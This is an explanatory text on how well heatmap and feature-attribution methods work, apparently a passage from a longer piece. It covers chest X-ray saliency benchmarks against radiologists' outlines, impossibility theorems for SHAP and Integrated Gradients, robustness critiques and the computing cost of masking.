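Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a heatmap method before relying on it in practice. Developers would train a network that is guaranteed to use a known feature, then check that the method highlights it. A hospital could do this with a watermark on its own X-rays. Failing the test would be a good reason to drop the method, but passing would be weaker evidence for trusting it, because a watermark is compact and easy to see, while early disease may be faint and spread over several places.

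## Chest X-ray heatmaps compared with radiologists' outlines

Zhou and colleagues could add watermarks to photographs of birds, but researchers can't add a real collapsed lung to an X-ray. Studies of real disease therefore have to compare heatmaps with a weaker reference, the outline that a radiologist draws around the abnormality. Radiologists often disagree about such outlines, so a heatmap's score is hard to interpret without knowing how well another radiologist would have scored.

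In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared heatmaps with radiologists' outlines. They used CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. Its labels give the findings in each X-ray but not their locations.

Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined the findings in the 668 test X-rays, and the study treated these outlines as the correct answers. To provide a human benchmark, three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each one. Both groups were told which findings were present, so they only had to locate them.

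The study covers ten findings:

- airspace opacity
- atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue)
- cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart)
- consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material)
- oedema
- an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the tissue around it)
- lung lesions
- pleural effusion (fluid around the lung)
- pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall)
- support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes

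Saporta and colleagues compared seven attribution methods. They ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on three convolutional networks, and Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion on only one of these, DenseNet121. Each map was an average over several trained versions of a network. Maps from a single version overlapped less with the radiologists' outlines for all ten findings, so a hospital that runs one trained version should expect somewhat worse maps than those in the study.

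### Grad-CAM against the radiologists

Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally localised best. Saporta and colleagues scored it only on X-rays that contained the finding, so that the network's classification errors wouldn't lower the heatmaps' scores.

| Grad-CAM compared with the human benchmark | Overlap (IoU) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly worse | 5 findings | 7 findings |
| No significant difference | 3 findings | 3 findings |
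| Significantly better | 2 findings | none |
| Average shortfall | 24.0% | 29.4% |
| Shortfall for lung lesions | 76.2% | 65.9% |

The shortfalls are percentages of the radiologists' own scores. For example, if the radiologists' overlap averaged 0.50, a shortfall of 24% would mean that Grad-CAM's averaged 0.38.

Grad-CAM did worse relative to radiologists in the pointing game, which only requires its hottest point to fall inside the outline, because this task is also much easier for people. Radiologists agree more on where a finding is than on where it ends. The benchmark group's points landed inside the outline more than 90% of the time for four of the findings, whereas their best average overlap, for cardiomegaly, was only 0.72.

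Grad-CAM scored higher than the radiologists on overlap only for atelectasis and consolidation. Its score for consolidation was 128% higher, or about 2.3 times theirs. Since overlap cannot exceed 1, the radiologists must have scored below 0.44. The result reflects the difficulty of outlining consolidation at least as much as it reflects Grad-CAM's performance.

Accurate classification does not guarantee accurate localisation. For support devices, the network's AUROC was 0.969, among its highest, but Grad-CAM's overlap was only 0.163. Its hit rate was 35.5%, compared with above 90% for the radiologists.

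Some of that gap comes from how thin the devices are. Suppose a heatmap marks a tube 4 mm wide with a band 25 mm wide, centred on the tube along its whole length. The overlap is 4/25 = 0.16, close to the observed score, and a hottest point placed at random across the band would hit the tube only 16% of the time. A doctor could still use this map to find the tube, but not to trace its edges.

Comparing heatmaps with the radiologists' outlines may also understate how faithful the heatmaps are to the network. Saporta and colleagues told the radiologists to ignore ECG wires and stickers on the skin. Patients with a central line often have ECG wires too, so a network could have learned to use the wires as evidence of a central line. A heatmap that highlighted them would then correctly show what the network used but still count as an error.

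### Small, long and irregular findings

Saporta and colleagues looked through the maps with a radiologist and noticed three patterns. The hot areas were usually much larger than the outlines. They often included healthy tissue when a finding had a complicated shape. When an X-ray contained several instances of a finding, the map tended to merge them into one large area.

To measure these patterns, they fitted the smallest rectangle around each outline. Elongation is the rectangle's long side divided by its short side. Irrectangularity is the share of the rectangle that the outline leaves empty, so a thin crescent scores high and a box scores 0. They rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and related it to overlap in a separate regression.

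| Property of the finding | Change in overlap from lowest to highest value |
|---|---|
| Size | +0.566 |
| Elongation | −0.425 |
| Irrectangularity | −0.256 |
| Number of instances | −0.115 (not significant) |

The effect of size is partly built into the score. If the hot area covers the whole finding, with area $L$, and spills over an additional area $E$, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{L}{L + E}$$

If a heatmap covers a whole finding plus an extra 5% of the X-ray, it scores 12/17, or 0.71, when the finding fills 12% of the X-ray, but only 1/6, or 0.17, when the finding fills 1%.

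Drawing an outline slightly too large also lowers a radiologist's score more when the target is small. Saporta and colleagues therefore also analysed the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists, and found that it too depended on size, elongation and irrectangularity, so the scoring method's effect on small targets can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that the coarse grid Grad-CAM stretches over the image also contributes. Because each regression used only one property, the results can't separate the effect of size from that of shape.

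Lung lesions had the largest shortfall on both scores, but there were few of them. The 95% confidence interval for the shortfall in the pointing game runs from 35% to 92%.

### Maps from a confident network

Saporta and colleagues found that heatmaps overlapped more with radiologists' outlines when the network's predicted probability was higher. They suggested that heatmaps could be safer to use when the network makes a positive prediction with high confidence.

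The relationship between probability and overlap was weak when all the findings were combined. Over 2,365 cases, a rise in probability from 0 to 1 went with a rise in overlap of only 0.109, and the rank correlation was 0.285. The correlation was much stronger for pleural effusion (0.690) and strongest for pneumothorax (0.734), although the pneumothorax figure came from only 11 cases.

The analysis is also biased towards finding that localisation improves with confidence. Saporta and colleagues included the network's false alarms and missed findings, and blanked every map whose predicted probability fell below a cut-off. A blank map cannot overlap an outline, so some of the least confident predictions automatically scored 0. When the team used the pointing game and only X-rays that contained the finding, confidence was positively related to localisation for four of the ten findings. A high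 probability is therefore not a reliable sign that the map is in the right place.

### Networks trained on outlines

Heatmaps can be compared with a network trained directly on outlines, as well as with human radiologists. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, used two public datasets, one with 10,675 X-rays and outlines of pneumothorax, the other with 14,863 X-rays and boxes around pneumonia. They trained classifiers on the labels alone and applied eight attribution methods: the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI. XRAI starts from Integrated Gradients and builds its map from whole regions of the image, adding the regions with the most credit first.

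For comparison, they trained a U-Net to outline pneumothorax and a RetinaNet to draw boxes around pneumonia. As a baseline, they also averaged all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation sets, which gives the same map for every patient. The table shows AUPRC on the test X-rays.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients (worst method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
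| Average of earlier outlines or boxes | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI (best method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on outlines or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that did better than the average map. For pneumonia, the average map, which is the same for every patient, would give a doctor a better location than any of the other seven methods. The average map contains information from radiologists that the classifiers never had, but none about the individual patient.

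The trained localisers had an even greater advantage, since radiologists had marked the disease in thousands of their training images. Their scores show what is possible with those annotations, but not whether a better attribution method could do as well with a classifier trained only on labels. XRAI scored within 13% of the RetinaNet on pneumonia, where the reference annotation is a rough box, but 45% below the U-Net on pneumothorax, where the annotation traces the outline of the air.

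Arun and colleagues recommend using a detection or segmentation network to locate disease. This is sensible where annotations exist or a hospital can afford them. The review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes one public source, VinDr-CXR, which has 18,000 X-rays with boxes for 22 kinds of abnormality.

### Localisation that does not depend on training

Arun and colleagues also randomised the InceptionV3 classifier's weights from the top layer down. A method passed if its maps before and after randomisation were less alike than its maps for two randomly chosen X-rays. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia.

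XRAI localised best but failed on both. Guided Backprop passed on both, although Adebayo and colleagues had found that its maps of photographs hardly changed. The input gradient did well in their test but failed here on pneumothorax.

Part of this reversal may arise because each method has its own pass mark. Noisy maps from two different patients already have little in common, so randomising the network can't easily make maps less alike than that. Separate pass marks remove the advantage that noisy maps have in the original test, but may put them at a disadvantage instead.

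In another comparison, which is easier to interpret, Arun and colleagues measured whether maps from the trained network localised disease better than maps from the random one. On pneumonia, training improved the maps of the input gradient, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI. It made no significant difference to Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop. For SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients, the random network's maps were better. XRAI's maps therefore benefited from what the network had learned, even though they kept much of their appearance without it.

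Arun and colleagues then trained InceptionV3 a second time and compared the two networks' maps by structural similarity. On pneumothorax, XRAI scored 0.643 and SmoothGrad 0.176, while two separately trained U-Nets scored 0.976. Maps usually differed more between InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 than between the two InceptionV3 networks.

Low agreement does not prove that the maps are wrong, because two classifiers can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, and then faithful maps should differ. A method that ignored the network would produce the same map for both classifiers, so high agreement is not proof of quality either. The U-Nets' near-perfect score may also be partly due to pneumothorax outlines leaving most of the image black.

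No method passed every test, though the tests don't all measure the same property. XRAI builds its maps from regions in the image, which could explain both its stability and its failure under randomisation.

### When the evidence lies outside the outline

All these localisation scores depend on the assumption that the classifier used signs of the disease, but it may have used other clues. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks for a simulated pneumonia screening task and tested them at other hospitals, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. The networks could recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from, which helps predict the diagnosis when pneumonia is more common at one hospital than another.

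The clue can raise a network's score a lot. Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of X-rays, and 30% of the first hospital's X-rays show pneumonia but only 2% of the second's. A network that recognises the hospital and ignores the lungs would reach an AUROC of 0.76 on the combined data, but only 0.5 within either hospital. As with the metal mark, a faithful heatmap for this network would miss the pneumonia.

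Medical clues can have the same effect. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air of a pneumothorax. The tube implies the disease, but much of the tube may lie outside the outlined air. They also note that an X-ray from a portable machine suggests a patient who is already in hospital, which may make pneumonia more likely. That clue is spread over the whole image and has no outline.

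Relying on a chest tube to detect pneumothorax is dangerous because the tube is a treatment for it. Suppose 80% of the pneumothorax X-rays in a dataset show a tube, compared with 5% of the others. A network that detects only tubes would find 80% of the cases with few false alarms. But it would miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis, unless they had a tube for another reason.

### Telling a bad map from a bad model

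Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their scores whether the network or the attribution method was at fault. They worry most that someone will reject a sound network because of a bad heatmap.

Altering the X-ray can show which areas affect the network's score. If the heatmap marks a corner of the film but leaves a known lesion dark, one can replace each area in turn with something neutral and record the score.

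| Replace the lesion | Replace the corner | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls | Score stays | The network used the lesion, and the map is wrong |
| Score stays | Score falls | The network used the corner, and the map is faithful |
| Score falls | Score falls | The network used both, and the map is incomplete |
| Score stays | Score stays | Either area is enough for the network, or it used neither |

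In the last case, replacing both areas at once distinguishes between two explanations. If the score then falls, the network could rely on either area alone, as with patches A and B in the toy slide. If the score stays high, the evidence is somewhere else.

It is better to replace the marked area with healthy lung tissue that matches its surroundings than with a grey rectangle, because no chest contains a grey rectangle and the network might react to the rectangle itself. Making the same replacement at a few unmarked places of equal size shows how much of the change in the network's output comes from the editing. The test needs many patients, because a single X-ray could mislead by chance.

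The test requires someone to guess the relevant areas first, but comparing groups of patients can reveal a confounder without such a guess. If a pneumothorax network's AUROC drops sharply when its test X-rays contain no chest tubes, the network probably relied on the tubes. A drop at a new hospital, like the ones Zech and colleagues were looking for, would also suggest a confounder, although a different mix of patients or different equipment could also cause the drop. Good results at the new hospital would not completely rule out a confounder, because chest tubes look much the same everywhere.

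None of these checks on patients tests the heatmap. That still takes a planted cue, as in the bird experiments.

In Arun and colleagues' results, some of the poor localisation probably comes from the methods rather than the network. All eight methods explained the same pneumonia classifier, so differences between their maps must come from the methods. Training moved the highlighted areas in the Grad-CAM and XRAI maps towards the pneumonia, which suggests that the network had learned to use at least some of the diseased area. SmoothGrad's maps got worse with training. A confounder elsewhere in the image could explain the SmoothGrad result alone, but it fits poorly with the improvement in the Grad-CAM and XRAI maps.

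### Networks that score each patch

Both studies used convolutional classifiers designed in 2015 and 2016, so their scores should not be applied to newer medical models without a new comparison. Newer work also changes the network itself, not only the attribution method. The review of chest radiography reports that attention networks with built-in knowledge of anatomy localise better. These networks learn to diagnose and localise together from image labels.

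*MedicalPatchNet* compares a network that scores an X-ray patch by patch with a standard network, EfficientNet-B0, whose heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM. Both networks learned from CheXpert labels without outlines, and the evaluation uses the outlines that Saporta and colleagues released. The two classify about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.907 and 0.908, so better classification can't explain any difference in localisation.

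The patch design also makes errors easier to trace. The heat on a patch is the network's own score for that patch, not an estimate that another method computes afterwards, so heat in the wrong place reflects an error in the network.

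## Two models with the same attribution and opposite behaviour

A heatmap can fall on exactly the right tissue without showing how the network's score would respond if that tissue changed. Two models with a single input are enough to demonstrate this:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = x - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin(2\pi x)$$

Both models output 1 at the input $x = 1$ and 0 at the reference input $x = 0$. With only one feature, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both reduce to the difference between those outputs, so $x$ gets a score of 1 in both models. Using many references spread evenly between 0 and 1 doesn't distinguish the models either, because $x$ then scores 1/2 in both.

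The slopes at the input are very different:

$$f'(1) = 1, \qquad g'(1) = 1 - \pi\cos(2\pi) \approx -2.14$$

Raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 raises $f$ to 1.1 but lowers $g$ to about 0.81. If $x$ were a loan applicant's income and the output a credit rating, an attribution of 1 would suggest that earning slightly more would raise the rating. Under $g$, any increase smaller than about 0.37 lowers it.

### The impossibility theorem

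Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the prediction at the reference (or minus the average prediction over several references). Linearity matters here for models that add up one function per feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. Each feature's score must then be what it would get if its own function were the whole model. Together, the two properties fix the scores in such a model:

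$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j)$$

The score depends on the value of $f_j$ at two points, and the function can do anything elsewhere.

The theorem also requires a "moderately rich" class of models. Roughly, the class must include models that behave alike near the input but differently further away. Functions made of a few straight pieces are enough, and a network with two ReLU neurons can produce one:

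$$h(x) = \tfrac{4}{3}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac{10}{3}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.9)$$

This function rises to 1.2 at $x = 0.9$ and falls back to 1 at $x = 1$. Its attribution is again 1, and its slope at the input is −2. Other weights would give any other slope, including 0, with the same attribution. A linear model can't do this, because two points determine the slope of a straight line.

Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to say whether a small increase in $x$ raises or lowers the output. Because $f$ and $h$ have identical attributions, the user answers "raises" with the same probability $q$ for both. The answer is right for $f$ with probability $q$ and for $h$ with probability $1-q$. These success rates add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss, and in this sense the methods can do no better than random guessing. More generally, for any rule that turns attributions into yes-or-no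 answers, the lowest success rate among models where "yes" is right and the lowest among models where "no" is right add up to at most 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to describing a model's behaviour near an input, identifying spurious features, and recourse, which means finding a change that would improve someone's outcome, as the loan applicant wants to do. The model $\sin(2\pi x)$ shows the problem for spurious features. At the same input and reference, $x$ has an attribution of 0, although the model's slope at that input is 6.28. A score of 0 therefore doesn't prove that small changes in a feature leave the model's output unchanged.

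Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem concerns what a user can't infer from their scores. Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof of a different claim, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes a separate problem from the poor overlap between heatmaps and radiologists' outlines of lesions. If $x$ were the brightness of a lesion, and the rest of the image had no effect, the maps for $f$ and $h$ would both assign all the attribution to the lesion and get perfect localisation scores. A doctor still could not tell from either map how the network would respond to a slightly fainter lesion.

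Attribution can still answer some questions about behaviour despite the theorem. In the one-feature models, the attribution is exactly how far the output would fall if $x$ were replaced by the reference. For a metal mark that is either present or absent, this may be all a hospital wants to know. With several interacting features the answer is less direct, because the method has to divide their joint effect between them.

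The guarantee of failure is also a worst case over all the models in the class. It doesn't establish how often trained networks behave like $h$. A result by Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, describes when the danger is small. They consider complete, linear methods that give 0 to any feature the model ignores. For a smooth model with features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the attribution is

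$$\phi(x) = \nabla f(x)\odot(x - x') + r, \qquad \lVert r\rVert_2 \le \frac{L\,d\,M}{2}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature, $M$ is the model's greatest curvature, and $L$ limits how much the scores can change when the model changes. If the model is nearly linear, $r$ is small and the attribution closely follows the slope. For $f$ the remainder is 0. For $g$ the slope term is −2.14 and the attribution is 1, so the remainder is 3.14, larger than the slope term and opposite in sign.

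The bound is less useful for real image networks because it grows with the number of features $d$, which can exceed 100,000. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending the result to ReLU networks by smoothing their kinks and then gradually reducing the smoothing. But as the smoothing is reduced, the curvature at each kink increases, so $M$ grows without limit and the bound no longer restricts anything. The network $h$ has such a kink at 0.9. Taimeskhanov and Garreau use the result to criticise the axioms, since methods that must resemble the product of gradient and input may share its faults.

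### Where the gradient fails instead

The plain gradient distinguishes $f$ from $g$, but it fails on a different pair of models. One is $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, the formula behind the three-patch slide, and the other always outputs 1. At (1, 1), the gradient with respect to each feature is zero in both models, even though the features produce the whole output of the first and have no effect on the second. Integrated Gradients, with a reference of (0, 0), gives the features credit only in the first.

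This is called saturation. The gradient correctly measures the effect of small changes, but it is not a good way to find out what the output depends on.

Saturation also occurs at the end of a classifier, where a sigmoid function usually converts the final score into a probability $p$. The slope of that function is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.001 at 0.999, so other things being equal, gradients are about 250 times smaller at 0.999 than at 0.5. This shrinks every pixel's gradient by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking within one heatmap, and taking the gradient of the score before the sigmoid avoids it. Saturation inside the network is harder to deal with because it can shrink some features' gradients to almost zero without affecting others.

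### Near and distant references

Moving the reference changes what Integrated Gradients can reveal about $f$ and $g$ at the same input:

| Reference | Attribution for $f$ | Attribution for $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.19 |

A reference close to the input gives $g$ a negative score, which matches its slope. But the user can't tell from the score how close the reference needs to be, because a model like $h$ could have its kink at 0.99 instead of 0.9. A nearby reference also brings saturation back. For $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$ at (1, 1), the reference (0.9, 0.9) gives both features a score of 0.

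SHAP usually takes its references from a dataset, so the explanation for one patient depends on the other patients in it. In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) tested this with three simulated groups of patients, A, B and C, and two measurements, $X_1$ and $X_2$. In one dataset, the outcome was $X_1 + 0.2X_2$ for everyone. In the other, the outcome was the same for groups A and B but $X_1 - 0.05X_1X_2$ for group C. They trained a network on each dataset and explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A, where the relationship was the same in both datasets.

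SHAP gave $X_2$ a positive score in the first case and a negative one in the second, although nothing had changed near the patient. The scores shifted similarly when Gajewski and colleagues replaced the networks with the exact formulas, so imperfect training did not cause the shift. LIME's scores were more stable.

Their own method, VARSHAP, keeps the Shapley formula but replaces absent features with values drawn close to the patient's own. It measures how much the output's variance falls when a feature is held fixed. For a linear model with independent perturbations, a feature with weight $w$ gets

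$$\phi = -w^2 s^2$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the perturbations. Squaring the weight removes its sign. The models $x$ and $2 - x$ both output 1 at $x = 1$ and both get a score of $-s^2$, even though one rises and the other falls. VARSHAP thus avoids the dependence on distant data, but someone seeking recourse still can't tell which way to move. It would also give nearly 0 to both features of $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1) if the perturbations were small.

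VARSHAP's practical gain over Kernel SHAP was modest in Gajewski and colleagues' benchmark. Its average rank over all models and measures was 3.39 in its best settings, compared with 3.74 for Kernel SHAP with references from the data. Kernel SHAP ranked first on the most common faithfulness score.

### Small changes to the input

*Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019) describes another weakness of feature attribution. An attacker can alter an image so slightly that the network still predicts the same class, but the attributions change greatly.

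Attributions can also be unstable for a model that outputs the larger of two numbers, $\max(x_1, x_2)$. With a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature at (1, 0.99) and all of it to the second at (0.99, 1), although the output is 1 both times. The Shapley values barely change, from 0.505 and 0.495 to 0.495 and 0.505. Since both methods were applied to the same model and inputs, the instability comes partly from the method.

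*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that many robustness tests count instability in the network as a fault of the attribution method. The tests rely on the network treating similar-looking images alike. In one example, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to each value in an image made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. If the network's output changes that much, a faithful attribution should change too. Discarding the misclassified copies isn't enough, because the score for the predicted class can still change a lot when the prediction doesn't.

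They therefore count two images as similar only if the network's scores for the predicted class are also close. For each original image, they train a small generator to produce such images and penalise it when the score differs too much from the original's. They then measure how much the attributions differ between the original and the generated images.

Kiourti and colleagues tested whether their measure depended on the quality of the network by comparing well-trained networks with ones trained for only one or two rounds. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the well-trained network was 83.9% accurate and the briefly trained one 56.9%. An older measure of sensitivity ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the briefly trained one. Kiourti and colleagues' measure ranked the methods in the same order for both.

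The argument about noise is convincing, but the new measure needs more support. Its consistent ranking is weak evidence, because a measure that ignored the network would also give the same ranking every time. The experiments allow the class score to differ by up to 5, which can change the odds of that class by a factor of almost 150, so outputs treated as similar may not be very similar. Taking the output into account was also not entirely new. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) describes stability measures from 2022 that already considered changes in the network's output and internal representation.

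Stability is also a poor measure of faithfulness. In Kiourti and colleagues' tests, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but the least faithful by their fidelity score, which works like Faithfulness Correlation.

Wei and colleagues use "robustness" differently, to mean that a method works equally well on different inputs. They altered the 15% of each time series that DeepSHAP had marked as most important. The network's normalised score fell by 0.66 on average, but in four examples they show, it fell sharply for two and hardly at all for the other two. Some of that variation may come from the inputs, since a prediction near the boundary between classes is easier to change.

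### Equally accurate models with different attributions

Retraining a model can change its attributions for the same input, as it did for the chest X-ray classifiers. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, compared accurate networks that differed only in their random starting point. Their attribution maps had an average correlation of just 0.52. Here too, the maps may differ because the networks work differently. If two features always agree in the data, one network may use the first and another the second.

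*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Complete here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. In the example, a faithful ranking would put a different feature first for each network, so it would change with retraining. Declaring a tie would make the ranking stable but leave the pair unordered. Unlike Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, this one is about choosing between several good models. A user who wants to explain one particular network can accept that another network would have a different ranking.

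### Replies in defence of Shapley values

One defence is that Shapley values measure a different kind of importance from the one the critics test. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports this objection to its own counterexamples, in which the values do not match the features that logically matter to the prediction. It replies that earlier advocates made a broader claim, that the scores would reflect any effect a feature might have on the output. That is a fair answer to those advocates, but it doesn't apply to someone who uses Shapley values only to divide up the difference between a prediction and a reference.

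Another objection is that counterexamples may be rare. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) acknowledges that it was unclear whether the earlier examples had come from a small number of possible cases, but its title states that the failures are pervasive. Some critics want to repair the method rather than abandon it. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) changes the function $v(S)$, which defines the prediction when only some features are present, and argues that the corrected scores are safe to use.

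SHAP is more reliable for models that add up one function per feature. *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, accepts that SHAP provably works for these models but warns against extending this result to complex ones. The proof does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because it uses more than one attribution. With a reference of 0, the scores for $g$ are 1 at $x = 1$ and 0.81 at $x = 1.1$, and scores at enough inputs would trace the whole curve. A user who plots SHAP values for many patients can learn about slopes that no single explanation reveals. In complex models, interactions between features blur such a plot.

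There is also some experimental support for individual SHAP scores. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features inside a language model and checked the scores on 100 sentences by removing those features. Scores computed for each sentence matched the direction of the effect better than scores averaged over many sentences. Their apparent advantage in ranking features by importance disappeared when the comparison included only features active in the sentence. Removing a feature is a large change of the kind SHAP is meant to measure, so the result doesn't conflict with the theorem about small changes.

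The post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* accepts many of the criticisms as guidance for research but objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on a method until its target is perfectly defined. This objection is reasonable if the user can check the result in some other way, but the loan applicant who follows a misleading attribution can't.

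### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding first what the user wants to know and then running the model on inputs that answer the question. To find out whether raising $x$ by 0.1 would help, the user can compare the outputs at 1 and 1.1. Those two runs distinguish $f$ from $g$, which an attribution of 1 could not do. Similarly, a user can replace a lesion in an X-ray with healthy tissue and record how the network's score changes.

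Questions about many possible changes need more runs, but often not very many. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether slight changes in exposure and contrast can overturn a diagnosis. If at least 5% of such changes do, the chance that $m$ random trials all miss them is at most

$$(1 - 0.05)^m$$

which is just under 5% for $m = 59$. The number of pixels does not enter the formula. If all 59 trials leave the diagnosis unchanged, the hospital can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of these changes would overturn it, though not that none would.

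The answer holds only for the kind of change the user chose, and an edit can still change the network's output simply because it is unrealistic. Direct queries also don't show which regions to test. A heatmap may help by suggesting a few. Without a shortlist, the user has to test the image region by region, running the network at least once for each.

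## The computing cost of masking a large image piece by piece

Masking an image one region at a time takes about one run of the network per region, which means about a dozen runs for a dozen regions and tens of thousands if every pixel is its own region. The objection that post-hoc attribution takes too much computation for large inputs applies mainly to methods that work this way. Other methods need only one or two runs, whatever the size of the image.

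### Counting passes

A pass is one run of the network on one input, either forward to make a prediction or backward to compute a gradient. Machiraju and colleagues cite estimates that a backward pass takes two to three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass.

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. The input gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, because the backward pass yields the derivatives for all the pixels. LRP also takes one pass in each direction. Integrated Gradients needs both passes at every step between the reference and the image. Occlusion needs one forward pass for the intact image and another for each piece it covers.

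For LIME and Kernel SHAP, the user chooses the number of masked images. A linear fit to $d$ pieces has $d + 1$ unknowns, counting the constant, so it needs at least $d + 1$ images unless a penalty limits how many pieces can have a nonzero weight. Accurate scores require more images. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) compares methods at about 100 masked inputs per feature, and the table uses that figure for sampled SHAP. The table's last column is for a pathology slide of 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, cut into squares of 224 by 224.

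| Method | 50,176 pixels | 196 patches | Slide, about 199,000 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| LRP | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion, one piece at a time | 50,177 | 197 | 199,001 |
| LIME, bare minimum | 50,177 | 197 | 199,001 |
| Sampled SHAP, 100 per piece | 5 million | 19,600 | 20 million |
| Exact Shapley values | a number with 15,105 digits | $10^{59}$ | a number with about 60,000 digits |

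On a processor that runs 1,000 forward passes per second on ordinary images, the input gradient would take about 4 milliseconds and Integrated Gradients 0.2 seconds. Pixel-by-pixel occlusion would take 50 seconds, and sampled SHAP would take 84 minutes for pixels or 20 seconds for 196 patches. Exact Shapley values for the 196 patches would take about $10^{48}$ years.

Machiraju and colleagues' table of computing requirements also lists gradients at one forward and one backward pass. For SHAP, it gives the exact formula, which uses $2^d$ subsets, although most users sample in practice. Their own method needs only forward passes, and they estimate that it is three to four times as efficient as gradient methods. The saving is useful for a model with billions of parameters, but it amounts to a few milliseconds per image for an ordinary image classifier.

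Each pass over the slide requires the network to process 199,000 patches, which takes over three minutes at the assumed speed. The input gradient would take 10 to 13 minutes, occlusion about 15 months, and sampled SHAP 125 years.

Masking can be faster if the network encodes each patch separately, as many slide models do, and then combines the results. Covering one patch leaves the encodings of the others unchanged, so software can store them and repeat only the combining step. If that step takes a millisecond, occlusion takes less than 7 minutes in total and sampled SHAP less than 6 hours. This shortcut doesn't work for a network that processes all the patches together from the start.

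### Larger pieces, coarser maps

The usual way to save passes is to mask larger pieces. Fumagalli and colleagues divide photographs into a 4-by-4 grid of squares, for which exact Shapley values take only 65,536 passes. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) uses 20 superpixels per image.

Suppose a lesion measures 16 by 16 pixels. Even if a method always ranks the right pieces first, the size of the pieces limits how well the map can overlap the lesion:

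| Pieces | Pixels in each | Passes for exact Shapley values | Best possible overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 squares | 3,136 | 65,536 | 0.08 |
| 20 superpixels | about 2,509 | about 1 million | 0.10 |
| 196 patches | 256 | $10^{59}$ | 1.00 if the lesion fills one patch, 0.25 if it straddles four equally |

The first two rows assume the lesion lies within a single piece. On a chest film 35 cm wide, each of the 16 squares is almost 9 cm across, which is coarser than the 7 by 7 grid of a Grad-CAM map from ResNet-50. Superpixels follow visible edges, so they can fit a sharply outlined object much better than one would expect from the table, but they help less with a lesion that fades into its surroundings.

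### Too few masked images

With smaller pieces, the budget may not cover enough masked images to determine the scores. The three-patch toy slide shows what happens. The network's score is 1 if patch A or B is visible and 0 otherwise. Kernel SHAP requires the three importances to add up to 1, the difference between the full slide and a blank one, and fits them to the scores of the masked slides. The result depends on which masked slides it happens to draw:

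| Patches visible in the masked slides | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A; B | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A; C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B; C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A; B; C; A and B | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
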